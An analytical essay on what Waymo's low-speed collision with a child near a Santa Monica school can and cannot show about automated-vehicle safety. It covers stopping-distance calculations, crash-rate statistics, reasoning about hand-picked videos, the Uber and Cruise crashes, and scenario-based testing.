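The stopping formula from the start of this account makes it possible to test Koopman's argument on the Santa Monica figures. Suppose that the child had appeared at the same distance ahead of the car, and that the car's delay and braking had been the same. By the earlier calculation, its braking took 17² − 6² off the square of its speed, so it would have stopped short of her from any speed below

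√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

So the car was only about 1 mph too fast to avoid touching her. This calculation doesn't require estimating the delay or how hard the car braked.

A similar figure for a human driver has to be estimated. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s² and the Waymo's delay was 0.2 seconds, the modelled human's delay was about 0.46 seconds and the child came into view about 4.7 metres ahead. A human with that delay could stop within 4.7 metres from about 12.8 mph. With a delay of 0.63 seconds, NIEON's shortest response time to a braking car, the figure rises to 13.3 mph, because a human who reacted more slowly and still hit the child at 14 mph must have had more distance when the child came into view.

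Keeping the distance the same is generous to the slower driver, however. A slower car also arrives later, and a child who steps out 4.7 metres ahead of it may be across before it gets there. The children whom a habitually slow driver is in danger of hitting are those who step out when the car is closer. A stricter comparison therefore keeps the time the same. Call T the time the car would take to reach the child without braking, so that D = v₀T. The formula becomes

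v² = v₀² − 2a(T − t)v₀

The unknown quantities now appear only in the product 2a(T − t), which we can calculate for each driver from the contact speed after a 17 mph approach. The Waymo can stop in time if it approaches at (17² − 6²)/17 ≈ 14.9 mph or less, and the attentive human can do so at (17² − 14²)/17 ≈ 5.5 mph or less.

| Approach speed | Waymo's contact speed, same distance | Human's contact speed, same distance | Waymo's contact speed, same time | Human's contact speed, same time |
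|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph | 16 mph | 22 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph | 10 mph | 17 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | no contact | 10 mph | 1 mph | 12 mph |
| 12 mph | no contact | no contact | no contact | 9 mph |

The Waymo never does worse than a human driving at the same speed, even at 25 mph. So, as Koopman argues, beating an attentive human doesn't show that the car approached at the right speed. The calculation also shows that a little more caution would have been enough. At 15 mph, the limit until 40 feet earlier, the car would have missed the child or barely touched her on either assumption. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph stretch, so it isn't clear whether the car sped up after leaving it.

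Koopman also claims that a careful human would have avoided the emergency stop, but this is harder to establish. On the stricter assumption, a human approaching at 12 mph hits the child at 9 mph, a higher impact speed than the Waymo's after approaching at 17 mph. But a careful driver who expects trouble may already have a foot over the brake, saving the 0.2 seconds that Waymo's ReD model allows for moving the foot between pedals. Even on the stricter assumption, a driver who saved that time and braked at 8 m/s² could have stopped in time from about 12.6 mph.

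There is little evidence on whether careful people drive past Grant Elementary at 12 mph. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* estimates, from a Saturday visit to the area, that 20 mph was about the most a reasonable driver could do between its closely spaced stop signs. The article argues that cars should creep at drop-off time. It also says that the Waymo was speeding in a 15 mph zone, which the NTSB's account contradicts.

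*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compares human and automated drivers turning left as a pedestrian crosses. In the 23 cases where the pedestrian hesitated, human drivers often slowed earlier on the approach, while the automated cars kept a steadier speed. That fits Koopman's description of human caution, but only nine of the cases involved automated cars, and the drivers could see the pedestrian.

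### Crashes avoided without an emergency

Waymo's own research strongly supports the idea that much of a car's safety depends on how it drives before an emergency. The sixteen conflicts on which Waymo compared its system with NIEON came from a larger study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). That study included 39 simulations with the Waymo as the responder and 52 with it in place of the driver who had started the conflict.

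If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo that kept to the limit might avoid the crash just by reaching the junction later. The researchers therefore timed each run so that it and the other road user would still collide if neither reacted. The other road user took no evasive action, even where the real one had. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. They counted a manoeuvre as urgent if the car braked harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second.

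| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided with no urgent manoeuvre | Avoided with an urgent manoeuvre | Less severe crash | Unchanged crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Of the 84 collisions that the simulated Waymo avoided, 72 needed no urgent manoeuvre. Scanlon and colleagues call conflict avoidance "the first line of defense". Waymo's statement about Santa Monica concerned only what happened after conflict avoidance had failed.

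The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. A car that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids those crashes, as nearly any sober and attentive person would. An ADS may also start conflicts in ways that human drivers don't, and a collection of human crashes can't include those.

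The 20 responder cases bear more directly on Koopman's argument, because somebody else had made the dangerous move and the Waymo still needed no hard braking or sharp steering. Eight of them were among the 15 conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and head-on vehicles. But a gentle manoeuvre doesn't necessarily show that the car approached cautiously. In some cases it seems to have detected the other road user early and slowed gradually, which depends more on good perception than on caution. Waymo did not run NIEON in these 20 cases, so they have no attentive-human benchmark.

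The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic. They included buildings, trees and other fixed objects from Waymo's maps, but generally no queued or parked vehicles that might have hidden a pedestrian. The Waymo avoided all ten pedestrians it met as responder, but those runs don't show how it would approach a child it could not see.

### Driving past a blocked view

Driving instructors have long taught that drivers should be able to stop within the distance they can see, and engineers have turned this rule into software. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tests three versions of a planner, the part of an ADS that chooses the car's path and speed, as a car approaches the crest of a hill. The simplest version considers only obstacles it can detect. Another adds a safety filter, which checks every plan against the places a hidden object could be or could reach,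 and intervenes if necessary. The proposed version slows down in advance so the filter doesn't have to intervene, and it can still stop if a stationary vehicle appears beyond the crest.

A child between two parked cars is a harder problem than a stationary vehicle beyond a hill, because the child moves and may appear only a metre or two ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car can stop within 2 metres only if it is travelling below about 10 mph, and within 1 metre only below about 6 mph. To guarantee stopping in time, the car would have to drive that slowly past every parked van.

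*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on hidden pedestrians. It scored slowing before the pedestrian appeared separately from braking afterwards. The researchers rebuilt 140 real street scenes on a computer and added a vehicle that blocked the view and a pedestrian who came out from behind it. The pedestrian became visible between 1.1 and 2 seconds before a car at the planned speed would have arrived. Each scene had a second version with the same blocking vehicle but no pedestrian, which exposed any model that braked for everything. The researchers then trained three research models on examples from a rule-based driver that slowed before the blocking vehicle in both versions.

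One of the models, ReCogDrive, plans a path from a camera image, the car's recent movements and a navigation command. After five rounds of training, its plans avoided the pedestrian 76.5 per cent of the time, up from 39 per cent. Its score for slowing in advance rose from 0.30 to 0.63, while its score for extra braking once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19. The model became safer mainly by approaching more slowly. Waymo's comparison with NIEON would not have measured most of that improvement.

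The researchers also tested ReCogDrive in a full-sized car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model got past safely in one of five trials and the retrained one in four. If the two were equally good, the retrained model would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in ten. When the dummy appeared, the retrained model was driving at a median speed of 6.4 mph with 3.6 seconds left before the crossing point, compared with 8.9 mph and 1.9 seconds for the original. The lower speed explains only part of the extra time, because the retrained car was apparently also further back when the dummy came out.

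### The warning signs on 24th Street

A driver can exercise contextual caution only if there are visible signs of a hazard. Koopman relied on NHTSA's mention of double-parked vehicles, but according to the NTSB, the child came out of a queue of vehicles, which is a weaker warning. She also got out through the right rear door, which faced away from the northbound Waymo, so the vehicle would have hidden much of her exit, the clearest sign that she might enter the road.

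The NTSB also reports more general signs that children might be nearby, which don't depend on the double parking. The car had just let out a passenger at the school, at about 8:30 on a Friday morning, and was passing a line of stopped vehicles with gaps between them. Its map or the road signs should have shown that it was still in a school zone. The crossing guard and the other children come from NHTSA's notice, which places them only "in the vicinity", so they may have been round the corner on Pearl Street. The NTSB's account gives good reason to expect children near the road, but much less reason to expect one to come out of that particular gap. That supports driving somewhat slower along the whole street more than braking sharply beside the fifth car.

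### Hindsight, rules and cars that are too slow

Critics of Koopman's standard have a fair complaint about hindsight, because for any collision, a table like the one above will include some speed at which the collision would not have happened. Changing Lanes finds this complaint weak for a school zone at drop-off time. It adds that pilots and doctors also have to use judgement, and that their professions review accidents against agreed standards without blaming someone for every bad outcome.

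One can also test the hindsight objection by working out how much time caution would have added on the mornings when no child ran out. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than 2 seconds longer, and at 12 mph it takes about 5.5 seconds longer. Even without knowing about the collision, one can judge that so short a delay is worth accepting outside a school.

Engineers also need rules for driving before an emergency, and researchers have written some. The survey *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes a controller that starts from the legal speed limit and lowers the speed according to how many pedestrians are nearby and how close they are. It also describes a monitor that can brake earlier, or leave more space around the car, near a school or on black ice. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous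 Everyday Scenarios* (2025) went further, recommending that cars act in anticipation even when it is uncertain whether a pedestrian or cyclist is there.

Choosing the numbers is harder than choosing the form of the rule. Estimates of the safe speed for a human driver on 24th Street ranged from 5.5 to 13.3 mph, depending on the assumptions. Where a rule applies also matters, because a car programmed to do 15 mph only where signs require it could have obeyed the signs and still been doing 17 mph when the child appeared.

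Caution can also make a car useless. On a 5-kilometre trip, driving at 12 mph instead of 25 would add about 8 minutes. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis overly cautious, and one said nobody in a hurry would choose a robotaxi. They also complained that excessive yielding led to frequent hard braking. Changing Lanes imagines the extreme case, a fleet that drives only on wide, empty boulevards after midnight, though it doesn't expect that to happen.

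Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they left scenes without pedestrians out of ReCogDrive's training, its rate of avoiding pedestrians rose from 75 to 94 per cent, but its progress score in those empty scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22 because it had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. When they included the empty scenes, the model kept most of its ability to get past a parked vehicle and still slowed in advance much more often than before training. The objection is a good reason not to crawl past every parked car in a city, but a weak reason not to slow down on one street at 8:30 in the morning.

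Another complaint is that it is unfair for investigators to be able to demand close to a complete record of what an ADS noticed and how it weighed it, when nobody asks a bus driver for one. Changing Lanes gives this complaint less weight because we would ask humans for the same record if they could provide it. But it argues that regulators should distinguish between examining a decision after a crash and making companies justify every decision in advance.

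The newsletter finds the harm from delaying robotaxis the hardest objection to dismiss. How much this matters depends on what the critics want done. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026) reports that leaders of the Teamsters, a union that says robotaxis threaten its members' jobs, asked California to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely. Leonora Camner, a parent who spoke for Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, argued instead that more Waymos, together with better street design and traffic calming, would make the streets safer for children. She considered distracted and speeding humans the more persistent threat. A suspension would shift all of Waymo's trips in the state to other drivers or cancel them, while slowing the cars near schools would add a few seconds to each passing trip.

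## How much does one well-handled emergency say about the crash rate?

Slowing down outside a school reduces the number of emergencies a driver meets, and braking promptly reduces how many of them end in a crash. The crash rate depends on both:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

These two factors can be called the conflict rate and the crash share. A well-handled emergency is one data point for estimating the crash share. It is almost no evidence that the conflict rate is low, since the car did get into a conflict.

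Suppose driver A meets 10 emergencies per million miles and crashes in 10 per cent of them, or 1 crash per million miles. Driver B meets only 3 and crashes in 25 per cent of them, or 0.75 crashes per million miles. B handles emergencies much worse than A but crashes a quarter less often. Someone who saw each driver in a single emergency would probably choose A as the safer one.

The severity of crashes also matters. If 5 per cent of A's crashes and 10 per cent of B's cause a serious injury, A causes 0.05 serious injuries per million miles and B causes 0.075, so A is again the safer car. Waymo's claim about Santa Monica is only about severity, since the car did hit the child.

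The crash share also depends on how hard the conflicts are. Suppose that 7 of A's 10 conflicts are easy, with a 1 in 28 chance of a crash, and 3 are hard, with a 1 in 4 chance. That gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 crash, as before. If A now slows down enough to avoid the 7 easy conflicts, it is left with 0.75 crashes in 3 conflicts, the same record as B. Its crash share has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, although it reacts exactly as well as before. A careful driver may therefore have a high crash share because it only meets the hard conflicts.

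### Reaction time and crashes by age

Koopman's contrast between young drivers with quick reflexes and old drivers with good records tests this argument on real people. The contrast is roughly right, but the claims about both groups need qualifying.

Talboom, De Both and colleagues (2021), in *Two separate, large cohorts reveal potential modifiers of age-associated variation*, found that reactions slowed with age among 75,666 people who took a simple online test. At MIT, Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed 49 people very short dashcam clips. Those aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds of video to detect a hazard and 388 to choose which way to steer, while those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605.

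The link between age and slower reactions is less clear in driving. In *Effects of Distraction Type, Driver Age, and Roadway Environment on Reaction Times*, Higgins, Avelar and Chrysler used recordings of 249 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of volunteers driving cars fitted with cameras and sensors. After allowing for phone use and type of road, they found that drivers aged 16 to 19 reacted about 27 per cent faster than all older drivers, but that reaction times hardly changed with age after that. In *Driving Behavior of Older and Younger Drivers in Simplified Emergency Scenarios*, Xiao, Dai and Xue (2025) found the reverse in a simulator, where 15 people in their sixties braked sooner for a pedestrian or an electric bicycle than 15 people aged 20 to 35. *Addressing cognitive impairment in drivers on hemodialysis through reaction time* calls the link "contentious"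 and finds no clear relationship in experiments that involve a surprise.

Crash records are firmer evidence. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) reports that American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015. The rate was 572 for ages 20 to 24, 314 for drivers in their forties and 241 for those in their sixties, the lowest of any group. It rose to 301 for drivers in their seventies and 432 for those 80 and over, still below the rate for drivers aged 20 to 24. Teenagers' higher crash rate has persisted. Using mileage from 2022, Weast's *Teenagers*, a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the rate for drivers aged 16 to 19 at over four times that of drivers aged 20 and over.

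Fatal crash rates follow a different pattern because they also depend on how severe the crashes are. In the AAA Foundation's figures, drivers aged 16 and 17 and drivers over 80 had nearly the same rate of fatal crashes, 3.75 and 3.85 per 100 million miles, although the teenagers crashed more than three times as often. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) shows the same pattern in newer figures, with rates of 7.5 at ages 16 to 19, 1.6 at 65 to 69 and 7.9 at 85 and over. It attributes the rise among older drivers largely to their being more easily injured.

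*Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) counted both crashes and near-crashes, but only those in which the volunteer driver was at fault. Its figures can be used to split the crash rate into how often these events happened and what share of them were crashes.

| Driver's age | Crashes and near-crashes per million miles | Share that were crashes | Crashes per million miles |
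|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 208.8 | 11% | 23.5 |
| 20–24 | 174.7 | 10% | 17.9 |
| 35–54 | 107.1 | 4% | 3.9 |
| 70 and over | 96.1 | 24% | 23.1 |

Teenagers and drivers over 70 had almost the same crash rate, but the teenagers got into more than twice as many critical events, and the older drivers' events were more than twice as likely to end in a crash. You could not have worked out which group crashed more from how a driver handled one event.

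The table also poses a problem for Koopman's side. Compared with middle-aged drivers, teenagers had about twice as many critical events but three times the crash share. Drivers over 70 had slightly fewer events but more than six times the crash share. So what drivers did once in trouble accounted for more of the difference between these groups than how often they got into trouble.

Handling an emergency well takes more than a fast reaction, though. Teenagers reacted fastest in Higgins and colleagues' sample, yet the odds that an event ended in a crash were 8.2 times as high for them as for older drivers. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 27.5, because it is based on only 22 crashes. In the raw counts, 8 of 49 teenage events were crashes, against 14 of 200 for everyone else. Higgins and colleagues suggest that inexperienced drivers may choose a poor manoeuvre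 or fail to complete it. In their data, the chance of a crash was also low and flat for reaction times up to about 1.5 seconds and climbed after that, so reacting even faster seems to have helped these drivers little.

Seacrist and colleagues' figures have limits. The 3.9 for middle-aged drivers is based on only about 22 crashes. The high rate for drivers over 70 doesn't match police records, probably because cameras also record bumps that nobody reports. Computers flagged near-crashes by hard braking or sharp turning, so a driver who corrects mistakes gently has fewer recorded near-crashes, which makes their crash share look higher. These drivers had also all made an obvious error, whereas the Waymo in Santa Monica was reacting to someone else.

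Skill in emergencies may also make the conflict rate worse. Weast reports that training in skid control and other advanced skills seems to increase crash risk, particularly among young men, possibly because it makes them overconfident. By contrast, Cox writes in *Older drivers*, another IIHS page, that many older drivers stop driving at night or in bad weather as their abilities decline. Cox adds that crash rates per mile may exaggerate older drivers' risk because they do much of their driving in cities, where crashes are more common than on motorways.

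### How far one success should move a belief

Suppose a good system avoids contact in 90 per cent of emergencies of a certain kind and an ordinary system in 60 per cent, and you think a company is equally likely to have built either. You then see its car avoid contact once. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, you multiply your odds by the ratio of the two chances, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Your odds that the company built the good system go from even to 60 to 40.

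That change is real but small. Before the event, you should have expected the system to crash in 25 per cent of such emergencies, halfway between 10 and 40. Afterwards, you should expect 22 per cent, which lowers your estimate of the crash rate by about an eighth. That estimate also depends on the conflict rate, which you have learned nothing about and which varied by a factor of two among the drivers Seacrist and colleagues studied.

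The calculation assumes that you would have heard about the emergency however it ended. If the company had 20 emergencies and showed you one that went well, the relevant question is how likely each system was to produce at least one success. For a system that succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n emergencies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the example is chosen from 20 emergencies, the chance that at least one was handled well is above 99.999 per cent for both systems, so a success doesn't help you distinguish them. Choosing from only three already removes most of the evidence.

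| What you see | Chance with a good system | Chance with an ordinary system | Your belief that it is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| One failure | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| A success picked from 3 emergencies | 99.9% | 93.6% | 52% |
| A success picked from 20 emergencies | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 50% |
| One success in a near-unavoidable crash | 30% | 10% | 75% |
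| One failure in a near-unavoidable crash | 70% | 90% | 44% |

The last two rows use different assumed chances because even a good system usually makes contact in a near-unavoidable crash. They show that a success few systems could have managed is stronger evidence of good reactions than a success in an easy case, provided the case wasn't hand-picked and really was that hard.

Suppose a good system handles 90 per cent of emergencies well and a poor one handles 60 per cent well. Eight successes in a row would then raise your confidence that a system is good from 50 to 96 per cent, provided that nobody had picked the emergencies and that they were different enough for each to be a fresh test. If all eight involved a child running out from behind a parked car in daylight, you would learn little about how the system would react to a cyclist in the rain. Even with eight varied emergencies, you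 would have learned that the system reacts well, but not how often it crashes.

### Videos of avoided crashes

Someone picked most of the well-handled emergencies that the public sees. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has posted several. KABC's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) describes one in which an out-of-control car hits a freeway wall and stops in the Waymo's path, and the Waymo goes round it. KTLA's *Waymo robotaxi takes evasive action to avoid dangerous drivers in DTLA* covers another, in which a driver in downtown Los Angeles swerves towards a Waymo to avoid a car that has braked in front.

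Waymo has many emergencies to pick from. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), cites company figures that add up to about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Middle-aged drivers in Seacrist and colleagues' study had 107 critical events per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about 4,200 critical events that year, and even at a tenth of that rate, it would have had about 420.

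A hand-picked clip could still be informative if it showed something an ordinary system almost never manages. If an ordinary system would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, it would have only a 2 per cent chance of producing such a clip from 20 emergencies, so the clip would be strong evidence that the system is better than ordinary. From 4,200 equally hard emergencies, the chance would be over 98 per cent. A spectacular video is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a larger fleet, which has more emergencies to pick from.

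Viewers also have to guess how an ordinary driver would have done, and they tend to guess in favour of the car they are admiring. For example, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) says one can "certainly imagine" a human driver missing the small dog and sees a good chance of tragedy had the car not been a Waymo, but concedes that "we can't know for sure". Plenty of human drivers also stop for dogs and children, but people rarely post videos of it because most of their cars aren't recording and it isn't news.

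People outside the companies also choose which clips to share. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a clip from Austin in which a driverless Tesla swerves away from an oncoming Waymo, which appears to have crossed the yellow lines while turning onto the road. An influencer shared the clip on X and praised the Tesla for detecting the danger early. The clip is limited as evidence about Tesla because admirers tend to share successes. It is somewhat better evidence about Waymo, because whoever picked it was looking for a good Tesla manoeuvre and captured the Waymo's apparent mistake only by chance.

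Waymo has published crash data without selecting which events to include. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact, however slight, in 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix. It reports 18 actual contacts and another 29 that, according to simulation, would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. The software is long out of date, but the list is complete, whereas a viewer of Dolgov's clips can't tell what the company left out.

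### A collision that Waymo had to report

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve their automated systems. Teoh and colleagues explain that the order at first covered any physical contact, and that since June 2025 its thresholds have been closer to those for human drivers' reports to the police. Koopman points out that Waymo's Santa Monica crash became known in some detail because the child's injury triggered a report. So Waymo did not pick this crash from 20 others for its good braking.

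Dolgov's videos show conflicts that ended without contact, but the federal reporting rule covers only crashes. If a child runs out and the car stops a metre short, the company has no crash to report, so the federal record leaves that conflict out. Calculating the share of conflicts that end in a crash requires counting both kinds in the same way.

The order required Waymo to report the crash, but Waymo could choose whether to publish its comparison of the car with a modelled human. A company could run that comparison after each collision and publish it only when the car did better. There is no evidence that Waymo does this, but readers can't rule it out unless a company publishes the comparison for every collision. This makes the comparison more like a hand-picked video than the crash report is.

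Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report lists the collision as number 30270-13850, a minor injury without hospitalisation. In a tally of all reported crashes, it would count the same as a 14 mph impact with the same kind of injury. Waymo called the event a demonstration of its safety benefit, but it makes the company's overall crash rate slightly worse. A rate of serious injuries would exclude it, so that is the better measure for anyone who wants to give credit for the braking.

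### What one event can establish

A single event is very good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. If Waymo's speeds are right, the Santa Monica collision shows that its ADS can detect a child coming out from behind an SUV, on a dry street in daylight, and slow by 11 mph before contact. But one collision is little help in judging whether it does so nine times in ten or six.

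A single event can establish a defect in the same way, and two crashes did so with large consequences. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph, the car travels some 110 metres in that time, more than four times the distance it needed to stop under hard braking, so the crash was far from unavoidable.

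The investigators traced the failure to choices by Uber's engineers. The engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The engineers had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking to guard against false alarms, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was on. Uber relied on a human supervisor to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

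In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The robotaxi's initial collision with her shows fairly little about Cruise's system, because the car had very little time to react. The dragging exposed a defect, because the software could start driving again without detecting that a person was under the car.

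Choosing where to end an account of an event can mislead people as badly as choosing which event to show. Cruise's first public statement said that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted that its report to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging. A video that ended when the car first stopped would have appeared to show a well-handled emergency.

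In both cases one failure outweighed many uneventful miles. This is partly because good and ordinary systems both succeed most of the time, so a success is expected and a failure is a surprise. If a good system succeeds 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 60 per cent, it takes four successes to make up for one failure. The more important reason is that investigators found out why the failures happened. Every Uber test car with that software had the one-second delay, so the finding applied to other pedestrians as well as Herzberg. Nobody carries out a similar investigation after a success. If one found that a car had braked in time because of a rule that holds on every street, we would also learn about much more than one event.

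In near-unavoidable crashes, however, failures are no more informative than successes, and may be less so, because any system is likely to fail. On the chances assumed earlier, a failure lowers the probability that a system is good only from 50 to 44 per cent, while a success raises it to 75. It is therefore a mistake for critics to treat every such collision as proof of a bad system, or for admirers to treat every narrow escape as proof of a good one.

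Finding a defect doesn't establish the crash rate either. Even a fleet far safer than human drivers will have crashes if it drives enough miles, and a defect may matter only in a situation that almost never occurs. Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both programmes, although such events may not be representative of automated vehicles in general. A very severe crash early on does give some evidence about the rate. At the rate that the AAA Foundation gives for middle-aged drivers, a fleet would have only about a 4 per cent chance of a fatal crash in its first 3 million miles, so having one would be a bad sign. Driving that far without one would be little evidence of a low rate, which takes far more miles to show.

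A defect also belongs to a particular version of the software. If the company fixes it, as Cruise tried to do by recalling 950 cars, the old crash is weaker evidence about the new version. But someone has to check that the repair worked, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

The most useful thing investigators could learn about the Santa Monica crash is probably why the car was going 17 mph. If the software can't slow down for a line of stopped cars outside a school, every Waymo running it has the same gap on every such street. If the car had already slowed down because of the school, that would be evidence in Waymo's favour that applies just as widely.

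## What do large sets of staged emergencies measure?

Real emergencies are rare, and nobody chooses which ones a car meets, so engineers stage their own. In scenario-based testing, they run a driving system through a set of defined situations, on a track or in simulation, and count how many it handles well. A company can stage thousands of emergencies in a few weeks, so it no longer has to judge its car by one event. But the engineers choose what goes into the set, so a type of emergency that makes up a tenth of it may make up half of the emergencies on the road, or almost none.

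### From a sentence to a single run

Engineers first describe a scenario in a sentence, such as "a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van as the car drives past". They then give a range to each quantity that could affect the result. The car might be doing 15 to 30 mph, and the pedestrian might walk or run at 1 to 3 metres per second and come into view 5 to 25 metres ahead. Finally, they choose one number from each range, such as 22 mph, 2 metres per second and 14 metres, to get a run they can simulate or stage on a track. Researchers on PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated driving, named these three levels of detail functional, logical and concrete scenarios.

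A scenario described in one sentence has a million variations if six quantities can each take ten values, even without varying the light or the pedestrian's clothes. No company can test them all, so engineers have to judge which details matter. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* gives the example of a car pulling out of a driveway in front of a Waymo. It makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five, because the encounter happens in the lane nearest the driveway. Parked cars that hide the driveway do matter, and so does free space in the next lane. These judgements are sensible, but if one is wrong, the set will lack the runs that would have revealed the mistake.

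### How Waymo's test works

Waymo's researchers published their method in 2022, using the launch of driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as the example. Those cars drove only on roads with speed limits of up to 30 mph. Waymo now drives on motorways too, so its current set of staged emergencies is presumably different.

The engineers build a set for each operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the company intends an ADS to operate. For San Francisco and Phoenix, they kept the relevant scenarios from the older service in Chandler and added situations more common in a dense city, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd into the road or someone jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. The finished set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle.

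Most scenarios began on a closed track, where staff safely acted out an encounter while a car's sensors recorded it. Engineers could then change the other road user's position or speed in the recording to turn a safe pass into an emergency. They built a scenario entirely on a computer when staging it on a track would have been too dangerous or impractical. The whole evaluation ran in simulation, using the driving software Waymo was about to release.

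To pass, the ADS had to perform at least about as well as NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive human. The engineers applied this rule to each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, and also to all vehicle conflicts combined and all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. Because of this grouping, good results with oncoming cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists. Within a group, though, the ADS could do worse than NIEON in some scenarios and still pass.

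Waymo compared the two drivers on the number of collisions and on the number of "serious injury events". A collision counted as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of an injury of level 3 or worse, on a standard six-level scale, reached a threshold:

| Who is at risk | Threshold for a serious injury event |
|---|---|
| People in either vehicle | 5% |
| A child on foot | 1.5% |
| Other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 10% |

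The threshold for children is lower because Waymo's injury curves for pedestrians did not account for age, and Waymo wanted to allow for the greater danger to a child. It also set NIEON to respond sooner in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which made the tests in those groups harder to pass. The ADS met the rule on both counts, but Waymo did not publish its scores for the groups.

A lower collision count in such a test doesn't always indicate a better driver. In a group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, the new software had more collisions than the previous version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder, and sometimes hit a pedestrian the old one would have missed. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the ADS still met the rule. That decision is reasonable, because passing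 close to a pedestrian at speed is bad driving even when it avoids a collision.

### What the test leaves out

The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so a conflict that the fleet meets every week counts as much as one it meets once in ten years. Waymo's researchers acknowledge this and say they aimed to check a representative range of skills, not to estimate a crash rate.

The test also excludes failures of the ADS itself, such as a broken sensor, which Waymo examines by other methods. It doesn't cover further collisions that an evasive manoeuvre might cause, as when a Waymo stops hard for a child and the car behind runs into it. And because the ADS is always responding to a conflict that another road user started, the scores can't show how often it starts one.

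Waymo's engineers saw little use in adding many scenarios where NIEON would easily avoid a crash or have no chance of avoiding one, because they expected the ADS and NIEON to get the same result in them. They wanted scenarios that separate good responses from bad ones, and they checked for this by rerunning NIEON with several different response times. If the faster and slower versions crashed about equally often in a group of scenarios, they added more scenarios until the difference was statistically clear.

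A standard formula shows why this makes sense. Suppose a good system avoids a crash with probability p₁ and an ordinary one with probability p₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, one needs roughly this many independent runs of each:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Kind of emergency | Good system avoids | Ordinary system avoids | Runs needed of each |
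|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 98% | about 2,300 |
| Moderately hard | 80% | 50% | about 36 |
| Near-unavoidable | 30% | 10% | about 59 |
| Almost hopeless | 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

Near-unavoidable crashes can be good evidence if better systems avoid clearly more of them, but they stop being useful when almost every system fails. Waymo's reasoning has a small gap, because an ADS may avoid a crash that NIEON can't, as happened twice in the sixteen Chandler conflicts. A set with few such cases may understate the advantage of a very quick ADS, although this doesn't matter much if the aim is only to check that the ADS is no worse than NIEON.

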